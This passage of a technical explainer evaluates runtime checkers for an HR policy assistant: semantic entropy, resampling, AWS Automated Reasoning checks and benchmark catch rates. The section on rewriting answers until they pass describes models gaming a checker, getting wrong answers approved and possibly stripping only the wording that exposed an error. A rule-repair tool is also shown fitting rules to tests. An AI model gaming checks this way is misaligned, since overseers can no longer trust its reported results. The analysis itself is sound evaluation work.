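Retrieved text tends to make a model's answers more uniform, whether or not the text is useful. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven uncertainty measures on two 7-billion-parameter models, with and without retrieved documents. For Llama 2 on one set of factual questions, average semantic entropy fell from 4.86 with no document to 4.37 with an irrelevant one and 3.19 with the right one. (They calculated it from token probabilities, so these values are on a different scale from the 0.61 above.)

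The irrelevant document lowered the measured uncertainty without making the answers more accurate. Entropy also fell, from 4.15 to 3.55 with a keyword search, in cases where retrieval had turned a right answer into a wrong one. A useful measure would have risen in those cases. Both models are old and small, so the numbers may differ for a current assistant.

*URAG* (2026) gives some evidence of the opposite effect. Adding ten random documents to the ten that a system had retrieved made most systems both less accurate and less certain on two of three question sets. Irrelevant documents can therefore make a model less certain when added to relevant text, even though giving one to a model that had no documents can make it more certain.

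Soudani and colleagues improved the measures by adjusting each uncertainty score according to whether the retrieved text supported the answer. When they used MiniCheck, the small verifier described earlier, to check for support, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.72 on the same question set, and it rose on two others as well. Most of the adjustment comes from comparing the answer with the text, which an employer could do without resampling. They also assume that the retrieved text is correct, which is not true if the handbook is outdated.

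Resampling could still help catch a dropped condition. If the assistant includes the 12 months' service condition in seven answers and omits it in three, the inconsistency exposes an error that a claim-by-claim comparison may miss. Resampling could also expose the made-up "8 weeks", though a checker that reads the source text should flag that figure anyway.

Asking again is less likely to expose a wrong answer when the question rests on a false premise. An employee might ask how to add unused sick leave to parental leave when no rule allows it, and every sample might explain how. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Signals based on answer probabilities separated the two halves barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58. Wagner didn't test semantic entropy, but the models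 answered both kinds of question equally fluently, so there is little reason to expect their samples to disagree.

### Changing the search, the question or the model

A checker can change what the model reads to look for errors that plain resampling misses. The survey by Alansari and Luqman distinguishes methods that resample the answer from methods that vary the question. For example, a checker could change an employee's "How much parental leave do I get?" to "I joined eight months ago. How long can I take off for a new baby?" If the system rewords the question before retrieval, it may also find different passages.

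*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2025) describes R²C, a method that applies this idea to systems that search several times while working out an answer. R²C returns to a randomly chosen step and either rewords the search or tells the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and search again. It can also have the model check its final answer against the documents. R²C calculates confidence as the share of these reruns that end in the original answer.

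The researchers tested it on five such systems, with 500 questions from each of three collections and Wikipedia as the source.

| Method | Average AUROC | Different documents retrieved per question |
|---|---|---|
| R²C | 0.82 | 24.7 |
| Start again from the question | 0.74 | 15.4 |
| Keep the documents and regenerate the ending | 0.71 | 5.8 |

Semantic entropy averaged 0.58 in this test, far below its 2024 result. Soudani and colleagues attribute the low score to its reliance on token probabilities. Counting the distinct meanings among the samples did better, at 0.68.

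For a policy assistant, a second search might return the current handbook after the first returned the old one. The sampled answers would then split between "12 weeks" and "6 weeks", and the checker could flag the disagreement. This only works if the current handbook is in the index. Searching again may also help less than it would with Wikipedia, which covers many facts on more than one page, because a company may state a leave rule only once.

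Another option is to ask a second model. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model always repeated the same error, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6 percent of them. They also ran the first model's answers through a second model and trained a detector on the second model's activations. On a smaller Qwen model's repeated science errors, a detector that used only Llama 3.1 70B's activations scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one that used the Qwen model's own.

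Other studies are less encouraging because they found that different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but the models matched substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models matched 97 percent of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent.

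These figures are compatible with the 9.6 percent. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model repeated an error, including those the second model got right. The other two studies counted agreement only among models that were wrong, on tests with a fixed list of wrong answers. A second model is therefore useful mainly when it gets the question right, which is unlikely when both models are given the old handbook and told to answer only from it.

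### Choosing the most typical answer

Resampling can also select an answer instead of just flagging one. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, describe a system called HUMBR that Meta uses to turn legal texts into specifications for engineers. Four models each write an answer at four temperatures, which makes 16 candidates. HUMBR scores the similarity of each pair as

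U(a, b) = α cos(a, b) + (1 − α) ROUGE-L(a, b)

The first term compares the answers' embedding vectors, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Meta sets α at 0.65. HUMBR picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others, or gives no answer if that average is below 0.8.

In a blind review, legal experts preferred HUMBR's draft to a human one in 30 of 37 comparisons. But the human drafts were at a disadvantage because they defined terms once for a whole document, and the reviewers, who saw only isolated extracts, marked the missing definitions as omissions. On a public test of interpreting contract clauses, HUMBR got 54.2 percent right, compared with 35.1 percent for a single answer and 39.2 percent for having a language model pick the most consistent candidate. At least one candidate was right 69.7 percent of the time, so HUMBR often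 chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

Meta's experts review every draft before anyone relies on it, so HUMBR's results don't show how it would perform as a runtime checker. Its similarity score also suits long legal drafts better than short policy answers. "You get 6 weeks' paid parental leave" and "You get 16 weeks' paid parental leave" share six of their seven words, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.86, and their embeddings would probably be close too. The pair could easily score above 0.8 despite the conflict, whereas semantic entropy would put the two answers in different clusters.

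Fang and colleagues also calculate how much repeated errors reduce the value of extra samples. If K models each produce M samples, and ρ is the correlation between errors by the same model, the samples are worth only

N = KM / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For one model whose errors always repeat (ρ = 1), ten samples are worth one. In their example of four models with four samples each and a 10 percent error rate, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 increases the chance of a confident wrong answer from about 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 10,000. Even that figure is too optimistic for an outdated handbook, because the calculation treats the four models as independent of one another, and all four would be reading the same passage.

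### Extra generations and delay

Semantic entropy with ten samples takes 11 generations, one for the answer and ten for the samples. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) also compares every pair of samples for entailment, which adds 45 comparisons. Farquhar and colleagues need fewer because they compare each new sample with only one member of each existing cluster, so nine comparisons are enough if all ten samples agree.

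Longer answers take more model calls to check. For whole paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Even with one question per claim, a policy answer containing three claims would need nine extra answers, plus the calls to split the text and write the questions.

Generating more samples can add less delay than the extra computation suggests, because the samples don't depend on one another and can run at the same time. Fang and colleagues say that running their 16 generations in parallel takes no longer than running one. The checker still has to wait for the slowest sample and then compare them all. R²C needs only about three generations to match methods that use ten, but its reruns start from steps in the original answer, so they can't begin until that answer is finished.

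A cheaper method is to train a small classifier, or probe, to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, without drawing extra samples. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), such probes add less than a millisecond per token, and their predictions correlate at 0.82 with the semantic entropy calculated from real samples. An employer using a commercial model would still have to pay for the samples, because the model's activations are hidden.

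## Can policy rules be written as logic and answers proved against them?

Language models can translate an employer's leave policy and an answer about it into logic, and a separate program can then work out whether the answer follows from the policy. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a checker that works this way, called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy", but that figure excludes answers whose translation into logic was ambiguous. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains the method and is a later version of a paper by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025).

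### Turning the handbook into rules

The system first splits the policy document into short passages. A language model looks in each passage for statements it can express as logic and writes them as variables and rules. If a rule contains a syntax error, the system sends the error back to the language model to fix. An and colleagues call the resulting list of variables and rules a policy model.

The parental-leave policy needs only two variables. One is serviceMonths, the number of complete months the employee has worked, and the other is leaveWeeks, the number of weeks of paid parental leave. The rules would be:

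`(=> (< serviceMonths 12) (= leaveWeeks 6))`

`(=> (>= serviceMonths 12) (= leaveWeeks 16))`

In this notation the operator comes first, and => means "if … then". The first rule gives 6 weeks to anyone with less than 12 months' service.

The model works through the document in pieces, so it may create two variables for the same thing. The system compares the variables' embedding vectors and merges those that are close together. If it fails to merge, say, tenureMonths and monthsOfService, a rule about one has no effect on the other, and the translation may assign the employee's 8 months to the wrong one.

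Each variable also has a description in plain English. AWS's customer guide *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translating questions and answers accurately. If a description is vague, such as "How long the employee has worked", the language model may not convert "2 years" to 24 months.

People can then vet the rules. The system warns them about contradictory rules and unused variables. It displays each rule in English using fixed templates, so no language model can introduce an error at this stage. Reviewers can also write test questions and answers with the verdicts they expect, or have the system generate test cases from the rules.

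Small errors in logical rules are easy to overlook. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a policy that should require 12 months' service for leave, and suggests adding a rule that refuses leave to full-time employees with 12 months or less. An employee with exactly 12 months has met the requirement, but under that rule the checker would prove them ineligible.

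### What the solver proves

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver tests the answers. This program either finds values of the variables that make a set of logical and arithmetical statements true together or proves that none exist. To test an answer, the solver looks for a case in which the rules hold and the answer is false. If there is no such case, the answer follows from the rules.

Language models first translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the situation, and a conclusion. When the employee with 8 months' service gets the answer "6 weeks", the premise is serviceMonths = 8 and the conclusion is leaveWeeks = 6. The first rule allows no other amount of leave for 8 months' service, so the answer is Valid.

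If the assistant answers "16 weeks" instead, the conclusion is provably false under the same rule, and the answer is Invalid. If the employee never mentioned their length of service, there is no premise about it, and "16 weeks" is Satisfiable because it is true for someone with 24 months' service and false for someone with 8. The system returns one scenario where the answer is true and one where it is false, which shows the developer what information is missing.

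There are seven verdicts. In the table, M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, and ⊨ means "entails".

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C (the conclusion must be true) | 8 months' service, "6 weeks" |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C (the conclusion must be false) | 8 months' service, "16 weeks" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | Length of service unknown, "16 weeks" |
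| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P (the premises can't be true under the rules) | An employee who mentions both 8 months' and 2 years' service |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The language models' translations don't agree enough | "Can they take leave?", with no sign of who "they" are |
| NoTranslations | The policy has no variables for the text | A question about the weather |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | An answer with hundreds of connected claims about benefits |

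The system tests for Impossible before Valid and Invalid because any conclusion follows from contradictory statements. If an employer loaded both the old and the current handbook, the rules would give a new employee both 12 weeks and 6 weeks, and the solver could "prove" any figure. Instead, the system returns Impossible and reports the conflicting rules.

A solver can also find cases that a language model overlooks. In An and colleagues' main example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. With the normal senior discount, a fee and tax, the visit costs $35.75, so two Claude models from 2025 approved the answer. But the park also sells credit at a reduced price. Using credit lowers the senior discount, but the visitor can still get in for $35.34 by buying some. The solver found this case and returned Satisfiable. Newer models might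 find it too, but the solver doesn't have to think of the case to find it.

### Errors the rules can catch

The solver tests answers against the rules, not the retrieved passages. If the rules come from the current handbook, "12 weeks" is Invalid even when the assistant copied it accurately from the old one. "20 weeks" and "8 weeks" are Invalid too. The checker can also catch the dropped condition in "16 weeks", which is difficult for a checker that compares claims with separate passages. But the employer has to update the rules whenever the policy changes, or the checker will reject correct answers.

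The unsupported addition is harder to catch. If the assistant answers "6 weeks, plus unused sick leave" and the rules have no variable for sick leave, the system returns Valid for the 6 weeks and reports the rest as untranslated. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* tells developers to look for untranslated claims, but its sample code for combining verdicts ranks NoTranslations as less serious than Valid, so a developer who relied on that code alone would treat the whole answer as Valid.

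An answer can also supply its own premise. An and colleagues translate "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" into a premise about the visitor's money and a conclusion about entry. Suppose an employee doesn't mention their length of service and the assistant writes, "Since you've been here over a year, you get 16 weeks". Translated the same way, this answer is Valid because the conclusion follows from the premise, even if the employee has only 8 months' service. An employer could prevent this by adding the employee's start date from its personnel records to the question. The two lengths of service would then conflict, and the verdict would be Impossible.

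### Three translations of each answer

The solver's proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate. If a language model records 8 months as 8 years, the solver will correctly prove that the employee gets 16 weeks. The system therefore has three language models translate each question and answer independently, then uses the solver to compare what the translations mean, so "serviceMonths < 12" and "not (serviceMonths ≥ 12)" count as the same.

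Each pair of premises P and conclusion C gets an agreement score:

score(P, C) = (number of translations that entail P ⇒ C and don't contradict P) / (number of translations)

The second condition is necessary because an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Without it, if an employee with 8 months' service were mistranslated as having 2 years, any claim about that employee would count as supported.

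Suppose all three models agree on the premise, but two translate the conclusion as 16 weeks and one as 6 weeks. The 16-week reading scores 2/3 and the 6-week reading scores 1/3. Neither meets the default threshold of 3/3, so the verdict is TranslationAmbiguous.

An and colleagues measured the effect of requiring translations to agree, using 563 answers about policy documents from a public collection and testing each answer three times. With one translation, the checker approved 4.8 percent of wrong answers and 28.0 percent of right ones. When all three translations had to agree, it approved 1.8 percent of wrong answers and 14.9 percent of right ones.

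The three models can agree on a wrong translation. As with resampling, comparing their outputs misses any error they all make, and a poor variable description could easily mislead all three in the same way.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

The language model wrote the rules in that test, with no human review. To find out how much review helps, An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy into rules and tested them before and after people corrected them. The 62 test items were statements from the policy, questions and answers from a language model, and questions and answers from three people. The researchers decided by hand which items were right.

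| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 11 of 44 (25%) | 20 of 44 (45.5%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The vetting took several person-hours, some of them spent on ambiguities in the policy. For example, it offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it's unclear whether passengers who still took the flight can claim one.

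Other problems came from rules whose exceptions appeared elsewhere in the document. An early passage rules out a refund if the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, but a later one allows refunds for passengers the airline refused to board. The language model had translated both as absolute rules. When a test answer correctly told such a passenger they could get a refund, the checker returned Impossible and listed the two rules. A reviewer could then write the exception into the first rule. Employee handbooks also separate rules from their exceptions, so an HR team should expect to do similar work.

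Even after vetting, the checker approved fewer than half of the right answers. It approved none of the 18 wrong answers, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A checker that approves 15 percent of wrong answers would have about a 5 percent chance of approving none of 18. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who corrected the rules, so the checker could do worse on new questions.

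### Rewriting an answer until it passes

Instead of sending an unproved answer to the HR department, a developer can give the checker's feedback to a language model, have it rewrite the answer, and check the new version. If "You get 16 weeks" is Satisfiable, the two scenarios show that the result depends on length of service. The model can then write, "You get 16 weeks if you've completed 12 months' service", which is Valid and more useful to the employee.

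An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses. At first, 9 percent of the answers were Valid, and after three rounds of rewriting 46 percent were. Success depended heavily on the first verdict:

| First verdict | Valid within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

When the policy has missing or overlapping variables, changing the rules works better than changing the answer. The rise to 46 percent doesn't show how many of the new answers were right, because the same checker guided the rewriting and graded the results.

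In a second experiment, on the public collection, An and colleagues used several checkers to guide up to ten rounds of rewriting. One checker used an LLM judge, and another used a judging prompt from FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers keep to a document. Human annotators had marked 14 questions in the collection as unanswerable from the source text, so a checker should not have approved any answer to them.

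| Checker guiding the rewriting | Approved at first | Approved after ten rounds | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Three LLM judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| One LLM judge | 42.0% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |
| FACTS Grounding prompt | 38.7% | 100% | 14 of 14 |

After only three rounds, the two looser checkers approved about 99 percent of answers. An and colleagues then gave the final answers to stricter checkers. The three LLM judges rejected almost half, and Automated Reasoning checks rejected about 90 percent.

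Those rejections don't prove the answers were wrong, since Automated Reasoning checks also fails to approve most right answers in this collection. The published figures imply that the three judges rejected about 43 percent of the answers that Automated Reasoning checks had approved, almost the same share as for the looser checkers. The unanswerable questions are better evidence because people labelled them, though there are only 14.

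Repeated rewriting gives a wrong answer more chances to get through. If a checker misses a wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and each rewrite is an independent attempt, a wrong answer has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). Showing the model what the checker flagged could raise that chance, because the model might remove only the wording that revealed the error instead of correcting it.

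Rewriting can also damage correct answers. The prompt in this experiment described the original answer as incorrect, even though the checker may only have failed to prove it. An employer would do better to allow only a few rounds of rewriting, test the final version with a different checker, and have a person handle questions that the policy doesn't answer.

### Tables, vague terms and delay

An and colleagues warn that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions, all common in benefits policies, can be hard to translate into logic without human vetting. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* advises customers to rewrite complex tables as plain statements where possible.

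Vague terms are a more basic problem. A handbook might require "reasonable notice" of parental leave without giving a number of weeks. A reviewer could create a true-or-false variable called noticeIsReasonable, but a language model would have to decide whether three weeks is reasonable, and the solver would not check that decision. Replacing the phrase with a fixed number of weeks would make the rule testable but would change the policy.

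Long documents produce many rules to review. An and colleagues' system turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a limit of 50,000 characters per source document, so an employer would have to split a long handbook. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends starting with a single section, such as eligibility for parental leave. AWS's service also works only in English.

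Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because of the three translations. An answer that needs three rewrites goes through four checks, which would add 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time to write the new versions. Many employees would look in the handbook themselves rather than wait that long.

The service reports verdicts but doesn't block anything, so the employer's software has to handle Invalid answers. In some kinds of request, developers also have to mark the text they want checked. If they forget, AWS returns the assistant's answer unchecked, without an error message.

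### Automatic repairs and outside research

Much of the work is correcting the rules, and AWS has begun to automate it. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two tools in June. One proposes changes to the rules so that they pass the customer's tests, and the other rewrites unclear variable descriptions and merges overlapping variables. A person has to approve the changes before they take effect.

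AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* demonstrates the first tool on an HR policy with four tests. The checker wrongly approved parental leave for a part-time employee with 8 months' service, because a rule gave leave to everyone after 6 months. The tool deleted that rule and added one that excludes part-time employees, and all four tests passed. But unless another rule grants leave to full-time employees, the checker can no longer prove that any of them qualify, and the tests evidently didn't cover this.

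AWS acknowledges that changing the rules to pass tests can move them away from the source document. It recommends comparing automatic scores of how faithfully the rules match the document before and after each repair. An HR team could also withhold some tests from the tool so that it can't adjust the rules to fit them.

Most of the researchers behind the results for Automated Reasoning checks work for AWS. Outside groups have tested similar methods, though not the AWS product. *interwhen*, by Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026), generates programs that check an AI agent's steps against a written policy. In one version, a language model also writes a machine-checked proof that each program matches a formal statement of its rule, so people need to review only the formal statement. The guarantee still depends on a language model extracting the right facts from the agent's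 work. AWS now has a similar tool, Greenlight, which checks agents' actions instead of their answers, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) also compares several translations by their logical meaning. Its developers removed 48 percent of the items in existing test collections because they were ambiguous or inconsistent, which suggests that many written rules have no single correct translation. When they applied the method to driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary, which is also why the sick-leave claim goes unchecked.

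*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns against using automatic translations in safety-critical systems without review by an expert in formal methods, even if the translations pass its own checks. Parental leave is not safety-critical in that sense, but few HR departments have such an expert. AWS instead relies on people who know the policy to review the rules in plain English. These reviewers are well placed to notice a missing exception but could easily overlook the difference between "more than 12 months" and "at least 12 months".

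## What do tests on handbooks and rule documents show?

Few published tests of runtime checkers use workplace policies. The closest match is a small study that uses a retailer's employee handbook. A larger comparison by AWS researchers uses government rules, and every checker in it that caught more than 90 percent of wrong answers also blocked at least 45 percent of right ones.

### A retailer's employee handbook

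*Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) uses the handbook of Lane Crawford, a retailer whose parent group employs Cheung. The test has just over 100 questions on subjects such as probation, salary, leave, benefits and uniforms. Each question comes with the handbook passage that answers it and three answers: one right, one partly right and one wrong.

For example, one passage gives the store's hours as 9 AM to 5 PM, Sunday to Saturday, and the question is about working hours. The right answer repeats the passage. The partly right answer gives the correct hours but the wrong days, Monday to Friday. The wrong answer gives the hours as 9 AM to 9 PM and adds that the employee doesn't need to work on weekends.

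Cheung's checker splits an answer into sentences and asks two small models, Qwen2 and MiniCPM, whether each sentence is correct given the question and the passage. The score is the probability that a model's reply begins with "yes". Some models give higher probabilities than others across the board, so the checker measures each score against that model's own average before combining the two. It then takes the harmonic mean of the sentence scores:

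s = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Low scores pull the harmonic mean down sharply. Two sentences scoring 1.0 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. The answer passes if the harmonic mean is above a threshold.

Every method Cheung tried separated wrong answers from right ones well, with F1 scores of at least 0.89. Partly right answers were harder. The best F1 score for these was 0.81, from using the two models together, which was 11 percent better than asking ChatGPT for a yes or no and 6.6 percent better than giving Qwen2 the whole answer at once. Splitting by sentence can't isolate the error in the partly right answer about working hours, because the correct hours and the wrong days are in the same sentence.

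### What an F1 score can hide

F1 combines two measures. Cheung treats right answers as the positive class, so precision is the share of passed answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that pass. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A single F1 score can describe very different checkers. If a test has equal numbers of right and partly right answers, as Cheung's does, all of these are possible:

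| Right answers blocked | Partly right answers caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.81 |
| 25% | 90% | 0.81 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

The last row is a checker that passes everything, so 0.81 is less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

Cheung also looked for the highest precision each method could reach while passing at least half of the right answers. Against wrong answers, MiniCPM alone reached a precision of 0.92 with a recall of 0.53, which means it caught about 95 percent of wrong answers but blocked 47 percent of right ones. The two models together had similar precision and passed many more right answers.

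The results depended considerably on how sentence scores were combined. Using the lowest score, the most cautious method, did worst on partly right answers, with an F1 of 0.66, about the same as passing everything. This is probably because it blocks more right answers. Using the highest score gave an F1 of 0.99 on wrong answers. This suggests that most of them were false throughout, though a policy assistant's mistakes are often subtler.

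The sample is also small. A rate of 80 percent measured on 100 answers has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is larger than some of the differences between methods. Cheung chose each threshold to maximize F1 on the same answers he used to compute the reported scores, so those scores are somewhat too high. This is the bias that Do Rosario and Atef measured, and it could easily be larger in a sample this small.

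The test also supplies the relevant passage every time, so it doesn't cover cases where the handbook is outdated or the search fails. Some labels are debatable too. For example, the passage about working hours gives the store's opening hours but not when any particular employee has to work.

### Other tests with workplace questions

SAP, the German software company, has tested an HR chatbot on a much larger body of policy text. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions SAP employees asked most, including whether maternity leave is paid and whether someone who falls ill on holiday can claim the days back.

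One HR expert rated 100 samples for truthfulness from 1 to 5, and an LLM judge rated them too. The correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation, depended on which model had written the answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | Correlation | Expert's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5, a small model trained on SAP's data | 0.73 | 3.67 | 3.36 |
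| ChatGPT | 0.69 | 4.09 | 4.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 4.41 | 4.80 |

The judge agreed least with the expert on the best model's answers, which it rated too generously. The lower agreement may be partly statistical, because small disagreements change the ranking more when most answers score 4 or 5. The judge's prompt also included a reference answer, which no runtime checker has, so a checker working only from the policy text would have a harder task.

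Afzal and colleagues also had trouble finding the right policy text. SAP's collection of about 50,000 articles contained many near-duplicates that differed only by region or type of employee. The better of their two search systems ranked the exact article first for only 22 percent of questions. That figure overstates the problem because a near-duplicate often contains the same answer, but sometimes the answer differs. In one of SAP's examples, employees in one country can take vacation only in full days. If the search returned another country's article, a checker could approve an answer that says half days are allowed.

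Most of the more recent workplace tests don't measure how many errors a checker catches. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used about 500 real queries from staff at Bloomberg, where an assistant searches sources such as wikis and policy manuals. The paper's system copies passages from the retrieved documents and checks whether each passage's five-word sequences appear in the original. It trims or drops text that doesn't match before a model writes the answer.

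With the larger of two Llama models, 93 percent of answers cited at least one document that experts had marked as sufficient, compared with 73 percent for an ordinary prompt. These answers can still misstate the documents they cite. The matching step would also accept a passage copied accurately from an old handbook.

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) tests assistants rather than checkers, using 500 questions about a fictional company with 500,000 documents. It leaves to future work any questions that ask for the latest document on a subject, though employees need that document when a policy has changed.

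### Government rules with conditions

The best source for catch rates and false-block rates on rule documents is the comparison by An and colleagues, who built the logic-based checker that AWS sells. They used *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), a collection made from 652 pages of the UK government's website. The pages explain public rules on subjects such as visas, driving penalties and benefits.

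Crowd workers in the UK saw a page's table of contents and opening section, then invented a situation and asked a question about it. Other workers read the whole page and recorded every answer, along with any conditions the situation left open. In one example, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get help paying for his funeral. She can if she is arranging the funeral in the UK, but she might not qualify if another close relative is in work.

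A handbook rule that gives 16 weeks' parental leave after 12 months' service has the same structure, so the collection is a reasonable substitute for a handbook. Some of its pages also cover grievances and redundancy. But the pages explain general rules to the public rather than one employer's benefits, and they average about 1,400 tokens, far less than a long handbook.

An and colleagues took 377 right answers from the collection and added 186 wrong ones:

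| How the wrong answer arose | Number |
|---|---|
| Altered to contradict the page, for example by changing "yes" to "no" | 112 |
| Condition removed | 56 |
| Contradictory answers merged | 4 |
| Question that the page doesn't answer | 14 |

The result is called ConditionalQA-logic. The 56 answers that leave out a condition are like the parental-leave answer of "16 weeks", which omits the service requirement. Every checker judged each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, 558 of them on wrong answers and 1,131 on right ones.

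### Catch rates and false-block rates

The published table treats approval as the positive result. The rates below instead measure rejection, and are the table's counts of rejected wrong answers divided by 558 and its counts of rejected right answers divided by 1,131. FACTS Grounding is the set of judging prompts described earlier, run here with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. RefChecker uses one language model to extract claims and another to check them.

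| Checker | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, one verdict on the whole answer | 51% | 12% |
| MiniCheck | 65% | 16% |
| RefChecker | 75% | 24% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 79% | 14% |
| FACTS Grounding, part by part | 85% | 29% |
| LLM judge with extended thinking | 91% | 45% |
| LLM judge | 94% | 65% |
| Three LLM judges that must all approve | 95% | 68% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 95% | 72% |
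| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 98% | 85% |

Automated Reasoning checks has the highest catch rate in this table, largely because it rejects almost every answer. A program that flagged 85 percent of answers at random would catch 85 percent of the wrong ones, and Automated Reasoning checks catches 13 points more than that. By comparison, SelfCheckGPT's catch rate is 65 points above its false-block rate.

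About 94 percent of the answers the AWS checker approved were right, compared with 89 percent for SelfCheckGPT. But the AWS checker approved only 11 percent of all the answers. Whether an employer should accept that tradeoff depends on what happens to the blocked answers.

Checking answers with logic also has no clear advantage over using a similarly strict language model. With one translation, Automated Reasoning checks caught about the same share of wrong answers as three LLM judges and blocked slightly more right answers. When three translations had to agree, the checks caught a larger share of wrong answers than any of the LLM judges did.

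Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught between 51 and 94 percent of wrong answers, depending on the prompt. AWS's researchers wrote the strictest prompt, which asked the model to sort answers into the logic checker's categories. In one of its examples, an answer granting parental leave after 2 years' service isn't fully valid if it doesn't mention a required form. A judge that follows this example will reject many answers that an HR department would consider correct. Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before its verdict, reduced the false-block rate from 65 to 45 percent and lowered the catch rate by less than 3 points.

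The comparison also runs the checkers at different levels of strictness. An and colleagues used MiniCheck's default settings, but a developer could raise its threshold to catch more errors, which would also block more correct answers. A fair comparison would need each checker's catch rate at the same false-block rate, and the table gives only one setting for most of them.

The rates combine all kinds of wrong answer, so they don't show how often the checkers caught missing conditions. The counts do give a minimum for the strictest checkers. With three translations, Automated Reasoning checks had only 10 misses in total. Even if all 10 involved missing conditions, the checks would have caught the error in 158 of the 168 decisions on such answers, or 94 percent. By the same calculation, the judge with extended thinking caught at least 71 percent.

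### Why SelfCheckGPT may look too good

SelfCheckGPT has a higher catch rate and a lower false-block rate than MiniCheck, although it compares an answer with fresh samples instead of looking for support in a document. The way AWS's researchers set up the test probably helped SelfCheckGPT.

SelfCheckGPT was designed to catch a model's own mistakes. In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three new answers to each question, and an older Claude model compared them with the answer being checked. The researchers had made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, so these were not Claude's own mistakes. If the new answers were correct, they would disagree with an altered answer.

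The result is closer to what an employer would get by having a capable model check the assistant's answers. SelfCheckGPT could catch well under 79 percent of an assistant's own errors, because the assistant can repeat them in every sample.

### What "over 99 percent soundness" means

An and colleagues don't lead with the catch rate. Their main measure is soundness, which they define as

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions).

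Automated Reasoning checks approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4 percent. The researchers chose this measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a request is to get a mistaken approval.

A checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent on soundness. LINC, an older system that translates text into logic for a theorem prover, had the highest soundness in the comparison, 99.9 percent, but it blocked 93 percent of right answers and failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness by abstaining, so they also report recall, the share of right answers approved.

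Soundness also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If b is the base rate of wrong answers and c is the catch rate, then

soundness = 1 − b(1 − c).

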